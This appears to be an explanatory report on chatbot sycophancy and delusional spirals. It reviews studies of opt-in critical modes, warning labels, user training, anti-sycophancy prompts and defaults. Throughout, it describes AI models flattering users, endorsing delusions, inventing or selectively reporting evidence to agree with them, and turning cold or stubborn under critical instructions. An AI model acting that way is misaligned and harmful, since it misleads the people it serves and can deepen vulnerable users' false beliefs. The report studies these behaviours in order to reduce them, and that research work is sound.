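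Flattery can affect everyone equally and still do most of its damage to a few people. Suppose that people's tendency to form unfounded beliefs follows a bell curve, and that a spiral begins at three standard deviations above the average. Without flattery, 1.35 people in every 1,000 are past that point. If flattery raises everyone's tendency by a fifth of a standard deviation, the number rises to 2.56, nearly twice as many. The additional people were already close to the threshold, but they were no easier to influence than anyone else.

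On this view, vulnerable users are one end of a continuous range, and a questionnaire about friends or personality wouldn't identify them. This partly weakens the selection argument. The more evenly risk is spread across users, the less it matters who opts in, and the closer the harm prevented comes to what average uptake would suggest, though uptake would still be low.

In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, however, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective. People who think a chatbot is objective have little reason to switch on a critical mode, so those most affected by sycophancy may be among the least likely to opt in. But participants judged the adviser after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because it had convinced them.

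People also seem to judge objectivity better when they can compare styles. In the Stanford study by Cheng and colleagues, participants found sycophantic and objective replies equally neutral, but each participant had seen only one kind. In the three-way choice, people who tried all the styles side by side were more likely to say the challenging one gave objective advice. ChatGPT users normally see one style at a time.

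### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, many ChatGPT users made a similar choice outside the laboratory. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed its older models, including GPT-4o. It had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that spring. After users objected, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, who at first had to turn on a setting called "show legacy models". The following week, VentureBeat reported, OpenAI put GPT-4o in the main model menu for all paying subscribers, and Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also said that OpenAI was working on a warmer personality for GPT-5.

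OpenAI took about a week to remove a step for people who wanted the more agreeable model, but those who want a more critical one still have to search for the setting.

Some people wanted GPT-4o for reasons other than flattery. GPT-5 had a troubled launch, with a fault in the system that chose which version of the model answered each question, and some subscribers relied on GPT-4o for creative work. But GPT-4o's warmth was a large part of its appeal, and some users had become strongly attached to it.

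OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Announcing this two weeks earlier, the company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since free users couldn't. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% probably meant hundreds of thousands of people a day choosing a model known for sycophancy over newer ones. Some of them may have been at high risk, and they would have needed persuading to turn on an opt-in critical mode.

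### What it takes to turn a setting on

In *A Behavior Model for Persuasive Design* (2009), the Stanford behaviour scientist B. J. Fogg argued that a person acts only when motivation, ability and a prompt occur at the same moment. Ability here mostly means how easy the action is. Motivation and ability can make up for each other, so people will do an easy thing they only mildly want to do, or a hard thing they badly want to do. A prompt, such as a notification, works only if the two together are high enough.

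Most users feel little need to turn on a critical mode because they are satisfied with the default, and a user in a spiral may be delighted with it. The control is also hard to find, and nothing in a flattering conversation reminds the user that it exists.

Timing makes opting in to a critical mode harder. Brooks was motivated whenever he asked ChatGPT whether it was just hyping him up, but nothing pointed him to a setting at that moment. An hour later, after another reassurance, he might have ignored a reminder. Continuing the conversation is much easier, because the chatbot's last message prompts a reply, which the user only has to type.

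Fogg's model is closer to a checklist than a tested theory, since nobody can measure motivation and ability well enough to predict exactly when a prompt will work. It fits the Finnish gambling trial, where a prompt during registration made customers far more likely to set a limit. A similar prompt could raise the uptake of critical modes, but mostly among people who are willing to be challenged. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered that option and choosing it took no effort, no more than a quarter took it.

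Companies can use the same techniques against their users, through manipulative designs often called dark patterns. These steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, for example by making it tedious to refuse. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered Americans an identity-protection service of doubtful value. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the share who accepted, and aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild ones, so even modest obstacles can affect some groups much more than others.

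A critical mode that is hard to find protects few people, whatever its designer intended. There is no public evidence that any chatbot company has hidden one on purpose, and menus are usually cluttered by accident. But companies have little commercial reason to promote a mode that users rate as less satisfying.

The best evidence for voluntary tools comes from research on phones. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their apps. People in this group could choose any limit or none, and many could postpone a limit when they reached it. Over 12 weeks, the group still spent 22 minutes (16%) less a day on social media, browsers and YouTube than people without the tool.

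That is a better result than the Finnish gambling prompt achieved. The participants had agreed to take part in research on their phone use, and the researchers had put the tool in front of them. More importantly, people who scroll for too long often know it, and many wish they scrolled less. Allcott and colleagues found that participants were only partly unaware of their self-control problems. A critical mode might work similarly for someone who knows they spend too many evenings asking a chatbot for reassurance, but probably not for a man who believes he has broken modern encryption, because he doesn't think of his conversations as a bad habit.

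### Complaints about flattery and reports that validation helped

Many users dislike flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched Reddit's ChatGPT forum for terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. The compliment at the start of every answer irritated some users. Others tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately weak business ideas or putting the same question to Claude or Gemini.

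The users had also worked out their own remedies. Some asked questions that gave no hint of the answer they hoped for. Others wrote custom instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, and one reported that starting an instruction with "Be" worked better than "You are". Some learned to skip over the praise, and others moved to another chatbot. The researchers' rough estimate, based on keyword counts, is that about 8% of the discussion concerned prompts or instructions for reducing sycophancy.

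The researchers searched for conversations about flattery, so that figure isn't an estimate of how many ChatGPT users have a critical mode on. The people in those conversations were also probably at lower risk than most.

Not all the critics were at low risk, though. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request, which made the anxiety worse. This user understood the problem and the chatbot's part in it, but still asked for the statistics. Another user believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, then lost all motivation after learning that the praise meant nothing. A critical mode might have helped at the start, but this user became suspicious only later.

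Other people in the forum were grateful for validation. By the same rough method, about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, much the same share as expressed serious concern. Users said ChatGPT's support had helped them recognise abuse, manage autistic meltdowns or be less hard on themselves, and some credited it with saving their lives. Many had been through trauma or had few people to turn to.

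Some of this support may not have been sycophantic, because a person who suspects that their partner is abusive may be right. A chatbot that automatically argued the partner's side could do real harm. It is also hard to tell from a user's own account whether validation helped or only felt good, since the user would write the same grateful post either way.

In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot did no more for people's emotional well-being than the neutral or the challenging one, although there were hints that using any of them was slightly better than using none. This suggests that most people can get whatever benefit there is without the flattery. But the study tested a cross-section of the public, so it doesn't settle the question for people in crisis.

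Users in the forum thought that isolated people and those with mental health problems were the most likely to come to depend on ChatGPT's validation. Many of those who said ChatGPT had helped them were isolated or had such problems themselves. These users are unlikely to choose a mode that seems to take away the support they value, especially if its name suggests bluntness. They might accept a chatbot that stayed warm but stopped endorsing unsupported claims, but no current preset advertises this combination.

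## Whether warnings, training and critical prompts protect those who use them

Users who want protection from sycophancy can learn to discount a chatbot's agreement, through a warning or training, or they can instruct the chatbot to agree less. Instructions look more promising. In recent tests, a carefully written instruction removed most of the sycophancy from several current models, while warnings and training did little to change how far flattery swayed people. But none of these studies tested people in a spiral, and the tests of instructions were far shorter than a spiral.

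### A perfectly rational user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether careful reasoning is enough to prevent spirals by simulating a user who never reasons badly. She is a Bayesian, so she changes her confidence in a claim by exactly as much as she thinks each piece of evidence justifies.

In the example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous, when in fact they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

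1. The user voices an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her confidence, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts, such as two news stories. Because vaccines are safe, each story has a 3 in 5 chance of being reassuring and a 2 in 5 chance of being alarming.
3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her. An impartial reply reports one of the two stories at random. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
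4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They cite earlier research that put the rate for real models at 0.5 to 0.7.

The first simulated user is naive and assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. Suppose she starts at 50%, mentions her doubts about the flu shot, and gets an alarming story in reply. She knows that a story is alarming 3 times in 5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2 times in 5 if they are safe. Bayes's rule gives her new confidence that they are dangerous:

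(3/5 × 1/2) / (3/5 × 1/2 + 2/5 × 1/2) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%

Each alarming reply multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. She passes 99% once she has had 12 more alarming replies than reassuring ones.

Her growing confidence also changes what the chatbot tells her. If π is 0.8, the chance that the next reply will be alarming is 48% when her confidence is 50%, 56% when it is 60%, and 80% when it is 90%. With an impartial chatbot, the chance would stay at 40% whatever she believed.

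Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π, and counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, since the chance of ever getting 12 extra alarming replies by bad luck alone is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached 50% at π = 1, when the chatbot only echoes the user. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every rate above zero, so agreement did harm beyond that of the false claims themselves.

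*The Dynamics of Delusion* found some evidence of the same feedback in real conversations. It fitted statistical models to the chat logs of people who had been through spirals. A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted much better than one in which the chatbot didn't influence the user. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users did so in 15.3% of theirs. The better fit shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, but it can't prove that they cause it.

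In the simulation, a critical mode lowers π, the chatbot's rate of sycophancy. If π is below about one in six, even a user who is nearly certain that vaccines are dangerous will tend to get more reassuring replies than alarming ones, so the conversation pulls her back towards the truth. Above that level, the conversation can keep her convinced. The threshold depends on the strength of the evidence, which Chandra and colleagues set arbitrarily, but it suggests that halving a sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% might not be enough for someone who is already convinced.

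### A rational user who knows about sycophancy

The second simulated user knows how the chatbot picks its replies but not how often it flatters (π), so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely. When she voices her worry and gets an alarming reply, she allows for the chance that it was flattery. With π averaging 0.5, the probability of an alarming reply is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.8 if vaccines are dangerous, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.7 if they are safe. Her confidence that they are dangerous therefore rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, instead of the 60% it would reach if she assumed the reply was impartial. A reassuring reply would still count in full and lower her confidence to 40%, because only an impartial reply would contradict her.

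A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous to the informed user than an extremely sycophantic one, because she has reason to trust it. She also learns about π from how often the chatbot agrees with her. If it nearly always does, she realises that its replies are worthless, and her confidence stays close to 50%. If π is 0.3, most replies are impartial, and she rightly concludes that the chatbot is worth listening to. A run of alarming stories, some real and some flattering, can then raise her confidence to 99%. She therefore spirals significantly more often than she would with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, but the rate falls once π reaches 0.6.

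Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate by choosing what evidence to gather, even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

The remaining risk is small, however. A rational user who starts at 50% and understands how the chatbot works can't often become 99% sure of something false. Probability theory limits the rate to about 1%, averaged over the values of π she considers possible, while the naive user's rate climbs to 50%. In the paper's own simulation, knowing how the chatbot works removes most of the danger from a very sycophantic one, although the paper is easy to read as a case against warning users. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots.

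They also simulated a chatbot that never lies but chooses which of its two stories to report. This partly protects the naive user, because the chatbot can't invent an alarming story when it has none. But the informed user spirals more often with this chatbot than with the one that makes things up.

Selective truth looks more like honesty than lying does. When a user voices a worry, an impartial chatbot replies with an alarming story 40% of the time, and a sycophantic chatbot that can lie replies with one every time. A sycophantic chatbot that has to be truthful can do this only when at least one of its two stories is alarming, which happens 64% of the time. Otherwise it has to tell her something reassuring, which makes it seem balanced. Its stories are also real evidence, so she can't dismiss them. A single alarming reply raises her confidence in the worry from 50% to 58%, compared with 53%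 when the chatbot might have invented the story.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that the harm of sycophancy comes from leaving out evidence against the user's hypothesis. In an experiment where people had to work out a rule behind sets of numbers, those who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds. A chatbot told to state only facts and cite its sources can therefore still give selective answers. Asking it for the best evidence against a claim would address the problem more directly.

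### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated user has one yes-or-no belief and one source of information. She can't ask a friend or another chatbot, and she can't close the app. She doesn't get lonely, lose sleep or enjoy praise. She also knows exactly how strong each kind of evidence is, while Brooks didn't know this about the code he was shown and couldn't check. The simulated chatbot's sycophancy rate never changes, while real chatbots respond to earlier parts of the conversation.

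Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That is reasonable for resistance through reasoning alone, and both Brooks and Torres kept spiralling after they became suspicious. But most people have sources of evidence that the simulated user lacks, and they would start out thinking the chance that they had broken modern encryption was far below 50%. The simulation shows how a spiral can happen without stupidity or illness, but its percentages aren't estimates of anyone's risk.

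### Warning labels

Real people may respond to a warning quite differently from an ideal reasoner. All the experiments on warnings and training described here used general users, mostly from paid online panels, and none recruited people in a spiral. Someone who has fallen out with a friend may be much easier to help than someone who believes the authorities are watching them because of their discovery.

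The most direct test of a sycophancy warning is an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning with an added statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed on screen throughout.

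The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people felt just as well understood, and the warnings didn't reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels could give a false sense of protection.

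The contrast between trust and influence is smaller than it sounds. The two explicit warnings lowered people's ratings of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. These drops weren't statistically significant, but they were not much smaller than some of the effects on trust. The researchers had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For these ratings, they couldn't rule out improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so by that standard it is still unclear whether the explicit warnings are ineffective.

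A large benefit is very unlikely, though. Cheng and colleagues' similar live experiment found a one-point effect on people's ratings of being in the right. A warning that cancelled half of that effect would have lowered the ratings by half a point. Unless the ratings varied implausibly widely, that is more than 0.20 standard deviations, and the warning experiment would have detected it.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons, besides the third-person effect, why the warnings did so little. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and none of the labels changed that feeling. A warning may also make people feel that they understand the system, and so rely on it more. The researchers didn't test either idea, but the first would be a particular problem for any remedy that only gives people information.

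### Training people to prompt better

Training can go further than a label by teaching people what to do. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imagined survival situations. They ranked the items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before receiving training and twice after it.

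All 60 participants watched a short video about AI and its tendency to flatter. Then 28 of them learned general tips for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to create a critical mode themselves by watching for agreement, keeping their own assumptions out of their prompts, and asking for criticism and supporting evidence.

GPT-4o tended to repeat people's mistakes, so those who began with worse rankings got worse advice. Training in criticism didn't reduce how often GPT-4o repeated a wrong choice. It did make GPT-4o much less likely to put the wrong item in the same position as the user had, with odds about a quarter of those in the comparison group. But the trained group's final rankings were no better than the comparison group's, and neither group improved significantly after the videos.

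The study had only 60 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also can't show what effect the video on flattery had, because both groups watched it. Still, the result makes sense if a chatbot uses whatever is already in the conversation. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have repeated the wrong items partly because the user had mentioned them, which wouldn't require any tendency to please.

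*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found support for this idea in four newer models. Each model received factual questions along with a user's wrong answer. The models moved towards that answer by about the same amount whether their reply was meant for the user or only for an independent grader. An instruction to stop trying to please the user may therefore address only part of the problem. Users may be safer leaving their own opinion out, but a user in a spiral has usually shared it many times already.

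Training may also wear off. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes students who became more discerning about AI during a course in which they saw it make serious mistakes. But these are a teacher's observations, and the paper calls for a randomised trial. It also cites research on misinformation, in which the benefits of similar training weakened after about 13 days without a refresher, a shorter period than the three weeks Brooks's spiral lasted.

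### A warning that did help

A brief warning has worked well against political persuasion by chatbots, which is a different kind of influence from sycophancy. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. The first study used GPT-4.1 to argue about housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 to argue about one of 15 political questions. Some participants first read that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to manipulate, and that they may present information "in a biased or selective way".

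Across both studies, the warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole didn't fall significantly.

The percentage makes the effect sound larger than it was. Without a warning, people's views moved by an average of about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the warnings reduced this by about 2 points. In the second study, the general warning narrowly missed statistical significance on its own. But the combined result is strong and shows that a few sentences of warning can change how people respond to a chatbot's arguments.

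### Why one warning worked and the others didn't

The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of chatbot push people in different directions. The political chatbots argued against participants' existing opinions, except with people who started near the middle, so participants only had to keep those opinions to resist. A sycophantic chatbot supports what the user already thinks, so resisting it means giving up a familiar and flattering belief. A warning gives people a reason to dismiss an argument, and they are probably more willing to use that reason on an argument they dislike.

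The topic alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another study, also about politics, in which warnings failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced. But the two experiments differed in other ways too. Orchinik and Rand warned people about deliberate manipulation, which sounds more threatening than a habit of agreeing. Their participants discussed public policy, while those in the warning-label experiment judged their own behaviour, and the models were different. A cleaner test would give everyone the same warning and vary only whether the chatbot argued for or against their opinion.

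If direction is what matters, a warning about manipulation could backfire in a spiral. A man who believes he has made a great discovery might remember the warning when a chatbot finally tells him he hasn't, and decide that somebody has programmed the chatbot to suppress the truth. Nobody has tested this, but Orchinik and Rand recognise a version of the problem. They don't know whether their warning would weaken chatbots' ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

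Warnings also depend on people recognising sycophancy when it happens. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix faulty models with the help of two chatbots, one that supported their misconceptions and one that corrected them. With the corrective chatbot, the students dropped more misconceptions and did significantly better. Yet 71% said they noticed no difference between the chatbots, and they rated the two equally helpful and reliable.

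This is good evidence that a less sycophantic chatbot can help people who use it. But unlike a critical mode, the corrective chatbot had a second model that compared each student's messages with the correct solutions and identified the student's misunderstandings for it. The study also shows why users can't easily tell if a critical mode is working, since most of these students might not have noticed if the chatbot had stopped correcting them.

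### How much an instruction changes the chatbot

Instructing the chatbot avoids some of these difficulties, because the user doesn't have to resist flattery that the chatbot no longer produces. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute compared the simplest instruction with a less obvious one. They wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements expressing different degrees of certainty. They gave all 440 versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two models score the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

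Statements produced much more sycophancy than questions, which produced almost none. Sycophancy rose further when the user wrote "I believe", and again with "I am convinced". It was also higher for claims in the first person than for the same claims attributed to "the user". A person deep in a spiral, who writes in the first person and with great conviction, therefore uses roughly the wording that gets the most agreement.

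Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" reduced sycophancy, but telling it to turn the user's statement into a question first reduced it more. The best method used a separate model to rewrite the statement, so that the model giving the answer saw only the question. The instruction not to be sycophantic achieved a little over a third of that method's reduction, measured on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of stating what they believe.

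In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested nine open-weight models on personal dilemmas and dubious statements, adding different cues to the same situation. An instruction to judge independently tended to reduce sycophancy, while signs that the user was upset or wanted reassurance often increased it. The type of question therefore matters, because a user who asks "I'm not crazy, am I?" is seeking comfort, unlike one who asks "Is this proof valid?"

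Dubois and colleagues tested only single replies, but in a spiral, what happens when the user pushes back matters more. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. A language model played a user who wanted a particular answer and adapted its arguments to each reply. Each side sent five messages. Another model then judged whether the chatbot had been sycophantic, and whether it had been cold, for instance by ignoring or distorting what the user had said about their feelings.

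Without any special instruction, the eight models were sycophantic in between 26.2% and 64.4% of test conversations. A prompt that told them to put accuracy first lowered the rate for every model, by between 24 and 57 percentage points. On average, the share of conversations in which a model gave way to pressure alone fell from 33% to 5%. A balanced prompt, tested on four models, kept the rules about holding a position but asked for warmth in proportion to what the user had shared.

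| Model and type of failure | Baseline prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, cold | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

These are the best results for critical instructions so far. They show that current models can disagree with a persistent user and that the right instructions can make them do so much more often. The balanced prompt is particularly encouraging given the evidence that users dislike criticism, because it removed about half or more of the sycophantic failures in each of the four models without making them any colder.

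The balanced prompt is close to a best case, since Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted it by hand to do well on their own scoring rules. They also placed their prompts where a developer's instructions go. A line that a user types into a settings box may influence the model less, and few users would write anything as thorough. The simulated users asked about everyday matters such as work and family, and the researchers selected difficult scenarios, so the failure rates don't show how often these models flatter people in ordinary use.

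Naveed and Fain also measured how often GPT-5.4-mini agreed with opinions that a user had stated. On one set of questions, their objective persona, the one users liked least, reduced agreement from 71.7% to 54.8%. A model that ignored the user's opinion would probably still agree about half the time, so the persona removed most of the excess agreement.

### Ready-made presets

No published test appears to have examined whether the Candid, Cynical or Efficient personality makes ChatGPT less sycophantic. The closest evidence comes from personalities that researchers wrote themselves. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 small open-weight models personas of varying agreeableness. In some models, the more agreeable personas supported the user's opinions more often, but other models showed no link or the opposite one. In some models, any explicit persona seemed to reduce sycophancy.

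Nobody can tell from a preset's name whether it makes ChatGPT more or less willing to disagree, or by how much. An effect found in one model might also disappear in the next. OpenAI could measure each preset's effect by running a public set of test conversations, such as the 500 scenarios from Pulipaka and colleagues, once with each preset.

### When criticism goes too far

The coldness that the accuracy prompt produced is a real drawback. In many of the cold conversations, the model spent its whole reply missing or brushing aside what the user had shared, or kept doing so after the user repeated it. A frightened or grieving person could easily go back to the default because of such a reply. Shorter accuracy prompts had a similar effect on most of the models Pulipaka and colleagues tried, and even one that explicitly allowed warmth made two of four models colder.

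Critical instructions can also make a chatbot less willing to commit to a correct answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three Chinese models on questions that included a user's mistaken belief. In some settings, an instruction against sycophancy reduced the shift from right to wrong answers by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with their reasoning modes off, two of the models, DeepSeek and Doubao, became uncertain about roughly a fifth of the questions they had previously answered correctly. An uncertain answer may help a user who already has doubts, but a user in a spiral could take it as permission to continue.

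Stubbornness is a more serious problem. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models changed their answers when a user disagreed and when a reliable source, such as a textbook, did. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed the reliable source only 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 98% of the time, even though half of the suggestions were correct. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 out of a maximum of 1 for the most advanced models). *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

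Pulipaka and colleagues found no such problem. Their models always changed position when the user gave good evidence, with or without the accuracy prompt. But the researchers regard that part of their test mainly as a check on the scoring, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

Telling a chatbot to hold its position could help or harm someone in a spiral, depending on when the instruction is given. A chatbot that rejects a worthless theory on the first day, and keeps rejecting it, is doing what the user needs. But if the user switches on a critical mode in the third week, the chatbot has already endorsed the theory hundreds of times, and the instruction might lead it to defend the theory against an expert's objection. This is a guess, since the experiments all began with the instruction already in place, but it is another reason to put the claim to a chatbot that hasn't seen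 the earlier conversation.

### Whether the instruction lasts

In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, as did 99% of the most severe ones. A user who tests a critical mode with a single question will therefore probably get a better answer than the same mode would give after an argument. *SPINE* (2026) tested conversations of up to 25 turns and found that every model gave in more often as the conversation went on. However, its simulated user challenged the model almost constantly, which most people don't do.

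A model may also gradually stop following a critical prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models departed from their instructions as conversations grew, in one case within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the instruction becomes a smaller share of the text the model is working from, until the conversation outweighs it. Newer models may follow instructions for longer, and even older models differed widely. In a demonstration in *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 kept to a set of writing rules over four turns that included conflicting requests, while a small Llama model broke them from the second turn.

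A reminder on the fourth turn immediately got the Llama model to follow its instructions again. A user could likewise maintain a critical mode by repeating the instruction every so often. But Brooks's conversation ran to roughly 5,000 exchanges, about 200 times as many as the longest of these tests. He would have had to keep asking for criticism while ChatGPT was telling him that he had changed mathematics.

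## What research on defaults says about changing the starting setting

A critical instruction can make a chatbot much less sycophantic, but under an opt-in system the user has to write it and keep it in effect. A company could instead turn on a similar instruction for everyone and let users remove it. Research on defaults suggests that many people would leave it on, including many who would never have turned it on themselves. The research gives less reason to expect this of people who are already attached to an agreeable chatbot.

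### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) identifies three main reasons people keep defaults, which it calls ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease means that keeping a default takes no effort, while leaving it may take a lot. In Chile, for example, people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later they needed a notarised statement. Endorsement means that people read a default as advice from whoever set it, so it works less well if they distrust the source. Endowment is the tendency to treat what one already has as the normal state of affairs. Any change then looks partly like a loss, and people usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

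Ease, endorsement and endowment all currently favour ChatGPT's standard style. A user has to find Candid in a menu, may assume that OpenAI picked the best style for most people, and is used to the chatbot as it is. If OpenAI made the default more critical, ease and endorsement would mostly encourage users to keep it. Endowment would do the same for new users, who have never known another style. But someone who has talked to an agreeable ChatGPT every night for a year would feel that the new default had taken something away.

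### Pension enrolment at one American company

The classic study of defaults, Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2000), concerns the 401(k), a retirement account into which American employees pay part of their salary. It used the records of a large health care and insurance company that changed its enrolment rules in April 1998. Before then, employees who wanted to join the plan had to fill in a form or make a phone call, and choose a contribution rate and investments. After the change, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they declined. It put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, and they could change the rate or the fund at any time.

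Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had been in the job for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. The company had also abolished a one-year wait before employees could join, which might have explained some of the difference. But among employees who had to sign up for themselves, participation was almost the same in a group with the wait (48.7%) and a group with a shorter wait or none (49.4%).

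Automatic enrolment raised participation most among the employees least likely to sign up themselves. When employees had to sign up, participation ranged from 13% in the lowest pay band to 68% in the highest. With automatic enrolment, the range was 80% to 95%. The participation gap between Black and white employees shrank from 21 percentage points to 7.

Madrian and Shea also compared automatic enrolment with financial education, such as seminars and newsletters. Earlier researchers had credited education with raising participation by 8 to 12 percentage points, while Madrian and Shea expected automatic enrolment eventually to add about 25 points across the whole workforce. Warnings and training about sycophancy resemble the seminars because they give people a reason to act but still rely on them to do it.

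Employees also tended to keep the default contribution rate, which was a drawback. Of those who joined automatically, 76% contributed exactly 3% of pay, a rate that only about a tenth of other participants chose. Many of them would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway at a different rate, and stayed at 3% only because it was the default. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%.

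Multiplying participation by the average contribution shows a net rise from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%, counting both savers and non-savers in each group. But Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes a warning from the published version of the study that automatic enrolment could lower total saving after only a few years. Presumably, more people sign up by themselves the longer they stay in a job, and they choose higher rates.

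A chatbot company could make the same mistake by choosing a very mild critical default. Some users who would have looked for a stronger setting might assume the company had already dealt with flattery. This would matter less than it did for pensions if few people choose a strong critical mode now, but it is still a reason to test how much a new default changes before relying on it.

The pension study also differs from the chatbot case because the company automatically enrolled only new employees, so nobody had to give up an arrangement they were used to. ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and most of the people a new default would affect are already used to the old one.

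### How much the effect varies

The pension result is larger than the average effect of a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In studies of yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely. The default clearly worked in 46 of the comparisons, had no clear effect in 10, and had the opposite effect in 2. Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated that about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how any new default will perform, particularly one as unusual as a chatbot's willingness to disagree.

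Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices, perhaps because people hold stronger views about the environment than about which product to buy. Their effects were also larger when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Surprisingly, how easy a default was to leave made no measurable difference. But this ease had to be judged by two raters, and few of the studies had varied it much, so the result doesn't show that burying a setting in a menu is harmless.

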